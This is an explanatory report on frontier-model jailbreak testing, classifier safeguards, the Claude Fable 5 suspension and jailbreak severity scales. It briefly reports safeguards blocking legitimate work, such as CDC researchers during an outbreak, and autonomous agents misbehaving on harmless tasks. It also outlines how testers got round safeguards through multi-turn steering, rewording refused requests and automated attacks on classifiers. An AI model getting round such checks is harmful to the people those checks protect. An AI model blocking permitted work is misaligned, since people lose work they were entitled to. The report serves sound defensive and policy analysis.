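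All 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's test were fixed in advance. Some sent a scripted second message, but none changed in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they wanted a minimum standard that any leading provider could meet with defences already in use elsewhere. AISI's experts do adapt their attacks, so they could get past a model's safeguards in an afternoon even if it had passed FAR.AI's test.

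### Conversations, covert tests and a competition

Cisco's tests, also from July 2026, were less reassuring about the leading products. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. They steered each conversation gradually around the model's restrictions, which a fixed attack can't do.

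In an earlier report on 15 models, Cisco urged developers to publish success rates for single messages and longer conversations side by side, and to have a person review any model with a gap of more than 15 percentage points. GPT-5.4 has a gap of about 22 points, so it would need a review under that recommendation.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The testers posed as ordinary users and used two scenarios. All four chatbots refused at first but later gave information that GAO judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests can't establish a failure rate, but they show that products from four companies could still fail when used by people without special access.

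Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards of the newest models, using both single messages and longer conversations. The results below are from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon's rate for chemical weapons was four times GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the gap between providers that FAR.AI found in the summer had not closed. These rates are low by 2023 standards but still well above zero, even though they cover the subjects that providers defend most heavily.

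Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models whose names it hides from them. In its competition of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Protection that stops most people can still do little against a practised minority. Nearly three quarters of the contestants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each.

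### Why the tests disagree

Depending on the test, attacks on Claude either failed or succeeded within five turns. Both results can be right, because the testers set different requirements for an attack.

| Test | Attacks | Subject | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Experts adapt them for minutes or hours | Mainly biological misuse | One method that reliably unlocks a range of requests |
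| Timm and colleagues | 1,500, fixed in advance | Weapons of mass casualty and cyberattacks | One attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests |
| Cisco, as Constantin reports | Conversations of up to five turns | Biological weapons | Information that the model should have withheld |
| Gray Swan | Single messages and conversations | Chemical and biological weapons | One attempt that gets past the safeguards |

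Suppose an attack works on 10 of 100 requests about biological weapons. A tester who needs only one alarming answer would count the attack as a success. Gray Swan's measure would give a success rate of 10%, while FAR.AI's screening would almost certainly discard the attack. If an expert then spent three hours improving it until it worked on 90 requests, AISI would record a universal jailbreak that took three hours.

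The subject of the requests can affect a test's results as much as the attack does. A provider that concentrates its defences on biology will look strong in a test about biology and weak in one about fraud or harassment, where the model may have only its trained refusals. Even within a defended category, AISI found malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak. Tests also use different judges, which alone can change a success rate by tens of percentage points, as the earlier comparisons showed. A ranking within one test is therefore more reliable than a comparison of percentages from two.

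### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

Users can rarely tell whether the model refused a request or the provider's filters blocked it. A business choosing a model needs to know which happened, because a copy of the model's weights includes its training to refuse but not the provider's filters.

In December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a safety index that assesses models and external safeguards separately. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations, one of which applies common jailbreak techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as mass-casualty weapons, offensive hacking, child abuse and self-harm, and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias. To keep a model from getting a top score by refusing everything, the score is a weighted average of the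 share of harmful requests refused and the share of similar but harmless requests answered, with more weight on the refusals.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their providers' own interfaces, so any filters count towards the result. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without classifiers, because a determined attacker would do the same. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker can get, but a closed model can score higher than an open one with identical safety training purely because of its filters.

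Let b be the share of harmful requests that the interface blocks, and r the share of the remaining requests that the model refuses. The share that gets a harmful answer is

(1 − b) × (1 − r)

Suppose two products each answer 1% of harmful requests. The first has no filter, and its model refuses 99% of them. The second has a filter that blocks 90%, and its model refuses 90% of the rest. If both companies released their weights, the first model would still answer about 1%, but the second would answer about 10%, assuming it refused the previously blocked requests as often as the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the first product on advanced hacking requests, since nearly all of its refusals came from the model.

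Benchmarks differ in how they score prompts that a provider's filter blocks. A Scale Labs leaderboard scores a blocked harmful prompt as no harm and doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, so a provider whose filter blocked every prompt would get a perfect score on both measures. Artificial Analysis avoids this mistake if it counts a blocked harmless prompt as a failure to answer.

Blocks also distort tests that have nothing to do with safety. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, developers using Claude Fable 5 through its API got a refusal whenever a classifier flagged their request, unless they had set Claude Opus 4.8 to answer instead. Testers had to either count the refusals as failures or credit Fable 5 with another model's answers. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of general ability.

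### How classifiers screen requests and answers

Input and output classifiers score how likely a text is to be harmful, and the provider's code blocks any text that scores above a threshold the provider chooses. An input classifier can catch an obviously harmful request with little compute, before the model starts generating a response. An output classifier can catch a request that was disguised well enough to get through, because a useful answer usually has to contain the dangerous information in some recognisable form.

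In early 2025, Anthropic published the best-known version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write many examples of both kinds, then translates and rewrites them to resemble known jailbreaks. The developers train the two classifiers on these examples. When a new danger appears, they can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the model that answers users.

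Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. People had earlier spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a stricter prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic opened the improved version to a week-long public challenge, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

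The 2025 output classifier could miss harmful answers that seem harmless when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that reads both together. A lightweight check, based partly on the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This takes about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the powerful classifier on everything. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

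Even with a low false-alarm rate, a classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will block 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to catch 99 of the 100 might raise the false-alarm rate to 1%, which would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop four more harmful ones. Whether that is worth it depends on the harm those four requests could lead to.

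Attackers can beat classifiers too. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers at AISI, reports an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers and also defeated GPT-5's input classifier. Timm and colleagues list it among the adaptive attacks they did not test, so Claude Fable 5's clean result does not show whether the model would withstand it. However, the search triggers a classifier many times before it succeeds. A provider that reviews an account's whole history could notice this pattern and suspend the account first, but would miss it by looking only at single conversations.

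Providers therefore combine several layers, which Anthropic calls defence in depth. If an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, both miss only 1%. But safeguards tend to fail on the same requests, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found. With a correlation of 0.5, both layers would miss

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.055

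or 5.5% of attacks. The second layer still nearly halves the failures, though it does much less than the simple multiplication promises.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The two models share one set of weights, as do their 5.1 successors, so comparing them is an unusually direct way to see what external safeguards add.

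Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that Fable 5 gives its users no unique ability to carry out such attacks. If both claims are right, the external safeguards account for the whole difference.

FAR.AI's researchers attacked the complete product, so their results don't show how much of Fable 5's resistance comes from its classifiers. Sending the same 1,500 attacks to Mythos 5 would help answer that question. Independent testers couldn't do this when the two models came out, because only Anthropic's chosen partners had access to Mythos 5.

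The classifiers around Fable 5 cover a few subjects. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists cybersecurity, research biology and attempts to distil the model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
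- High-risk uses, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, are routine work for security professionals but look the same as an attack. Anthropic blocks these as well, until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other models can already find, mostly help defenders. Anthropic allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
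- Harmless uses, such as debugging or studying for a security certificate, should go through. Any block is a mistake.

The blocked requests in the last two groups make up most of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifier's threshold well below the point where harm begins, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. An attacker who shifts the classifier's output slightly will usually reach only material that was blocked as a precaution. If the threshold were exactly where harm begins, every small error in the wrong direction would let something dangerous through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

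Anthropic rated the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 as minor and said it got no further than this margin. Within about two and a half weeks, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Retraining the model itself to refuse would probably have taken longer and could have changed its behaviour elsewhere. This speed is an advantage of external safeguards, but blocking one reported technique doesn't show how the system would handle the next.

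Anthropic also said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. These claims come from the company that sells the model, but FAR.AI's independent test supports them for fixed attacks.

### Who pays for the protection

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who gets a weaker model's answer loses a little quality, but people whose legitimate work resembles an attack lose more. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection usually caught from rodents. A classifier that processes only the text can't distinguish a public health laboratory from someone pretending to be one.

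Vetted access, as with Mythos 5, is one way round this problem. The provider checks who the customer is, then relaxes the safeguards for that customer alone. This works for a security company or government laboratory that can prove its identity, but rather badly for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. It also makes accounts at approved organisations a new target for theft, because they come with the looser safeguards.

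These drawbacks are small for the online shop. Few customers ask about viruses or network intrusion, and a question about kettles would rarely be blocked by mistake.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided to pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Models already on sale stayed available. The decision fits the evidence from the tests above. A safeguard that lets through a small share of attacks may be tolerable for a model that adds little to what attackers can already do, but the same share becomes harder to accept as the model's abilities grow.

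### When the weights are public

The limits that OpenAI acknowledged when it released gpt-oss apply to every open-weight model. A provider can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run it. AISI's experts broke open-weight models much more quickly than well-defended closed ones. They broke some closed models about as quickly, though, so keeping the weights private gives a provider the chance to defend a model but does not guarantee that it will.

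Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write their harmful test requests and collect sample answers for the judges. They used other open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models frequently refused to. An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can likewise switch to a jailbroken open-weight model, losing only whatever extra ability Claude Fable 5 has.

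Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models also differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This comparison is better evidence about the models' training than about filters, since an agent can misbehave on a harmless task that no misuse classifier would block.

Developers of open-weight models can keep dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some texts on biology. This safeguard doesn't depend on refusals, because a jailbreak can't extract instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous from a model that never learned them. AISI describes early evidence that removing certain sources can prevent a harmful ability while leaving harmless ones intact, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the technique is in practice. It is also hard to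 apply to hacking, because attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

Strong safeguards on the leading closed models can still give defenders time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn that an ability exists and when criminals can use it cheaply. During that period, software companies can fix the vulnerabilities the new models find, and governments can prepare for misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen fast, so the buffer shrinks from the day the first such model appears, however good its classifiers are.

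## Whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability, and how its severity is judged

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker do something a system's owner meant to prevent. A researcher who finds one in a company's software usually reports it privately, and publishes the details after the company has fixed it. If jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, AI providers should probably follow a similar process. If they aren't, a jailbreak report is closer to a complaint about a bad answer, which a company can ignore. In June 2026, American officials forced Claude Fable 5 off the market because of one reported jailbreak, when the industry had no agreed way to measure the severity of jailbreaks.

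### The case for calling jailbreaks vulnerabilities

The case rests on three premises: the provider has put a protection in place, an attacker can defeat it repeatedly, and harm can follow.

The protection is easiest to identify when a provider runs classifiers, because ordinary code blocks whatever they flag. Providers also test trained refusals before release and rely on them, although a refusal is only a tendency and a sceptic could say there was never a barrier to break. In OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, trained refusals provided nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's protection. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability, since every leading model comes with constraints and a jailbreak gets round them. Strictly speaking, this makes the jailbreak the exploit, and the vulnerability is the gap in the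 model's training or the provider's filters, which can stay open to other exploits after the provider blocks one.

A jailbreak that works repeatedly is a real weakness rather than a lucky answer. The CERT Coordination Center's note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that relied on a historical setting. When the centre tested it, ChatGPT removed the tester's message for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. Better-defended products also fail. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that researchers have found a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help with cyberattacks.

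Harm from jailbreaks is harder to document. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. Neither case shows how much the models added to what these people could already do.

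An attacker who jailbreaks a leading model today can probably use most of its ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* describes tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but more capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks reduced those models' performance very little. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models in early 2025.

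### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A typical software vulnerability lets an attacker cross a boundary between users, for example by reading another customer's orders or taking over an account. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot only gets text from a model they could already use. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in 2025, when it called a reported failure a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture.

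This objection is fairly convincing for a product that treats all its users alike, but less so for Claude. Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5, which is for vetted customers, differ only in their safeguards. A jailbreak that gave a Fable 5 user the abilities Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5 customers would resemble what security engineers call privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers.

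Jailbreaks are also harder to repair than software flaws, which an engineer can often fix for good by changing a few lines of code. Google, which leaves jailbreaks out of its vulnerability programme, says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 report partly supports them, since its new classifier blocked the reported technique almost completely. But nothing known about safety training suggests that a provider will ever close every gap. Resilient Cyber draws the opposite conclusion from Google's, arguing that if companies can never fully solve a security problem, they need a standard way of deciding which cases to deal with first.

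An attacker gains little from a jailbreak if the model only repeats information found in any library. That is a good reason to call the failure minor, but it is still a vulnerability. Similarly, a bug that exposes a list of already published phone numbers is still a bug, though the company can reasonably fix it last.

The three premises hold for many jailbreaks, and the objections mostly concern how serious those jailbreaks are and how fully anyone can fix them. In practice, a researcher's options depend more on which organisations accept jailbreak reports than on how "vulnerability" is defined.

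### Who accepts reports of jailbreaks

CERT/CC handles jailbreaks much as it handles software flaws. It notified OpenAI of the historical jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published a note 45 days later, calling the problem a vulnerability in the title. CERT/CC warned that criminals could use such a jailbreak to produce phishing emails and malware on a large scale, and could hide their activity behind a legitimate service. It also reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. In April 2025 CERT/CC used the same procedure for the two jailbreaks that affected several companies' chatbots.

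Companies are much less consistent. The table shows the situation Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an NDA is a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids the researcher to talk about the findings.

| Channel | Who can report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment and no NDA; the researcher can tell other providers, and can publish after agreeing the timing |
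| Anthropic and OpenAI, CBRN jailbreaks | Researchers whom the company admits | A bounty, an NDA, and no outside disclosure without the company's consent |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nobody, through their vulnerability programmes | Google offers feedback buttons in its products; SpaceXAI offers an email address |

The programmes that exclude jailbreaks cover conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to someone else's account. This exclusion turns the access-boundary objection into a company rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found that they could label a single response as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it. They got no acknowledgement and could not track what happened next.

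They attribute the difference between Anthropic's two channels to outside pressure, because the company opened the cyber channel after the government acted against Fable 5. That is plausible, but secrecy is also easier to justify for biological weapons. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, whereas instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose much of their value once the company has fixed it. That could justify keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed. Anthropic's rules for the CBRN programme cover even jailbreaks it has already resolved.

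Researchers outside these programmes also take a legal risk. Testing for harmful answers violates the providers' usage policies, and companies' promises not to take legal action against good-faith security researchers may not apply if the programme excludes jailbreaks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Google received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic even though its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks, so the grade does not reliably indicate how a company will treat a jailbreak report.

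### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received a Department of Commerce directive placing both models under export controls, which governments use to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its older models available. If the online shop had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have had to switch models that evening.

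The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic, the researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Willison quotes a fuller account from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who built Microsoft's first bug-bounty programme. In her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

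Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can fix bugs and check that the fix works. Willison quotes her as saying that the capability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". By the definition of a jailbreak used here, she is only partly right. Fable 5 refused the plain request and answered a reworded one, so the researchers got round a working safeguard. But they got ordinary defensive work, which Anthropic had blocked only as a precaution.

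#### The government's reasons

The letter to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern, but officials told the company they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, adds that Amazon had shared its report with the administration, that officials believed the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also reported a fear that hostile actors could bypass the protections against malicious use.

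These reasons are stronger than many critics allowed. Anthropic had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using similar abilities, and three days after the release nobody outside the company could be certain how broadly a new jailbreak would work. Kahn quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who argued that Anthropic had promoted its models as weapons so often that a government was bound to believe it. If officials wait for proof that a jailbreak is universal, attackers may use it before they act.

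The directive was still an odd way to address a jailbreak. As written, it would have let an American criminal continue using Fable 5, and it kept Mythos 5 from vetted foreign partners who didn't need a jailbreak. Both features make more sense if the government's main concern was foreign access. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found even that concern hard to reconcile with the administration's willingness to export advanced AI chips to China.

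Some observers suspected a political motive. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. This history doesn't show why officials acted in June, but a directive without technical details was bound to encourage the suspicion.

#### Anthropic's reply and the end of the controls

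Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique a narrow jailbreak and said the government had so far offered only verbal evidence of it. The company said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known. It also said it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards beforehand with the American government, Britain's AISI and private organisations, and no one had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading provider could release a new one. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

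Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers had not accessed any ability unique to Mythos 5.

These are the company's own tests, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The Commerce Department's testers praised the safeguards, but that does not mean they endorsed the comparison with weaker models.

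On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, but he did not say that they had overestimated the jailbreak.

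By then Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises and the new classifier may have contributed as much to ending the controls as the comparison with weaker models did. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

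With an agreed severity scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the same thing. Officials were worried about what an attacker might reach through Fable 5, and Anthropic cited what the researchers had actually reached.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In early July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had been working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four criteria:

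- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target, task or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
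- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, scores 0.

The criteria separate the skill needed to carry out a jailbreak from the expertise needed to use its output. A jailbreak that takes great skill with language models but produces work that would impress a professional hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. If its output mixes good and useless material that only an expert could sort, the capability gain falls, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement the model was supposed to replace.

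The sum of the four scores determines the level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, even if the technique is public, easy and works on everything. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the provider has no quick way to block the technique.

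Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

This means a score can fall while the jailbreak still works. If a provider takes six months to deal with a report, weaker public models may have caught up by then, and the report may no longer be urgent. The people who assign a score should therefore record its date and the tools they used for comparison.

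If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique gave no capability gain and would be CJS-0. That score is a little convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale just after the finding had cost it more than two weeks of sales. The rule is still sensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's options does little harm, but whoever chooses the comparison has great influence over the score. A provider that scores its own failures also decides how fast it has to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start work on countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

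In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's first three criteria. Ferreira compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The approach now has support beyond one company, but the Forum's members would still be grading failures of their own products.

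### A formula that rewards reach

0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them quite differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a number from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV is the share of vendors whose models the technique works on. 0DIN caps the number of vendors at five.
- BM is the share of individual models it works on, with a cap of 31.
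- RT, for retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works. If nobody can adapt the technique to a different subject, RT is 0.
- FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, as a score out of 100 divided by 100.

Suppose 0DIN tests a technique on ten models, two from each of five vendors. It works on three of five subjects, and the answers average 80 out of 100. The table compares the result if the technique works on all ten models with the result if it works only on one vendor's two models.

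| Variable | Works on five of five vendors | Works on one of five vendors |
|---|---|---|
| BV | 5/5 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| BM | 10/10 = 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| RT | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| FD | 80/100 = 0.8 | 80/100 = 0.8 |
| Score | 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.24) = 8.2 | 10 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.18 + 0.24) = 5.0 |

The answers are equally good in both columns, so the entire 3.2-point difference comes from reach. The difference would be the same whatever the subjects and the quality of the answers.

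Counting vendors can credit a technique for success on models that might have answered the plain request anyway. 0DIN partly recognises this weakness. It doesn't accept a technique that works only on Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R, because it considers these too willing to break their own content policies. But once a technique also works on one other vendor's model, the formula gives full credit for the rest. If those three companies were among the five vendors, BV would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and add 1.5 points. Subtracting each model's base rate, as in a proper test of transfer, would correct this.

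The formula also has no term for what an attacker gains. One of 0DIN's five standard tests checks how much of the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book a model will reproduce, although the book is widely available in libraries. A technique that works on every vendor, model and subject with perfect fidelity scores 10, even if everything it gets the models to produce is already easy to find. On Anthropic's scale, by contrast, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated CJS-0.

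The two scales can also disagree the other way round. Suppose a jailbreak works on only one of the ten models, a very capable one, and only for finding a certain kind of software flaw, with a fidelity of 0.9. Its JEF score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 3.35

If no other tool can find such flaws, the same jailbreak could get the highest score for capability gain, and assessors could raise its overall level further if it had uncovered a critical flaw. 0DIN's number helps in deciding which techniques deserve study and payment, but capability gain is the better guide to whether a model should be withdrawn.

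### Whether reach makes a jailbreak more serious

If a jailbreak works on more providers' models, its score under 0DIN's formula can rise but not fall, while its score on Anthropic's scale may fall. Anthropic's scale defines breadth by tasks and targets, so working on several companies' models doesn't count toward it. Capability gain on that scale depends on what else is available, including other AI models, so if five companies' models all give an attacker the same help, each seems to add nothing to the other four.

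This reasoning holds if the other four models give that help to anyone who asks plainly, because a jailbreak of the fifth then gains the attacker nothing. It fails if all five refuse the plain request and the same text jailbreaks them all. Nobody could get the help from any of them until someone found that text, yet each provider could point to the other four and score its own case at zero.

The comparison should therefore cover what an attacker could get without the technique. Anthropic's draft refers to tools and information that attackers already have, which fits this reading but doesn't require it. Accounts of the Fable 5 case differ on this point. Anthropic said in June that other public models could find the same flaws "without requiring a bypass". Kahn reported that the company believed the same jailbreak would get similar abilities out of other models, including GPT-5.5. Only the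 first version implies that the capability gain was zero.

The comparison should include other known jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for each of the two worst-defended models in its test would cost an attacker less than $300. A new jailbreak of a better-defended model adds little if one of those two can already do the same task. The worst-defended provider therefore lowers the severity scores of jailbreaks in other providers' models, but only for tasks its own model can do. A jailbreak of a more capable model still gives attackers something new when it helps with tasks beyond that.

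A jailbreak's reach across models also affects how much harm a repair prevents. If one text works on five equally capable models and four of the providers block it, an attacker can still get everything from the fifth, so the first four repairs prevent little harm until the last provider acts. A low severity score may therefore be a fair guide for one provider working alone, but it would be a bad guide for anyone who could persuade all five to act together. A technique that works on several providers' models needs a score for the technique as a whole as well as one for each product. The overall score should rise with reach, as 0DIN's does, but only if the technique gives attackers something they couldn't already get.

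### Why such findings are hard to report

When a software flaw affects several companies, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The researcher or a coordinator tells all of the companies privately and agrees with them on an embargo, typically of a few months, so that they can prepare fixes. CERT/CC has organised this since 1988. No single company can hold back the findings indefinitely, and the public learns of the flaw when disclosure is safer.

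A researcher with a jailbreak that works on five providers' models will struggle to follow this practice. Some of the five have no suitable channel for reporting it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's CBRN programmes require an NDA, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether these agreements allow the researcher to warn the other companies. The jailbreaks that work most widely are therefore the most likely to stay with the first company told about them. If the researcher publishes instead, attackers can use the jailbreak on every provider that hasn't yet blocked it. An embargo has no natural end for open-weight models, because the provider can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

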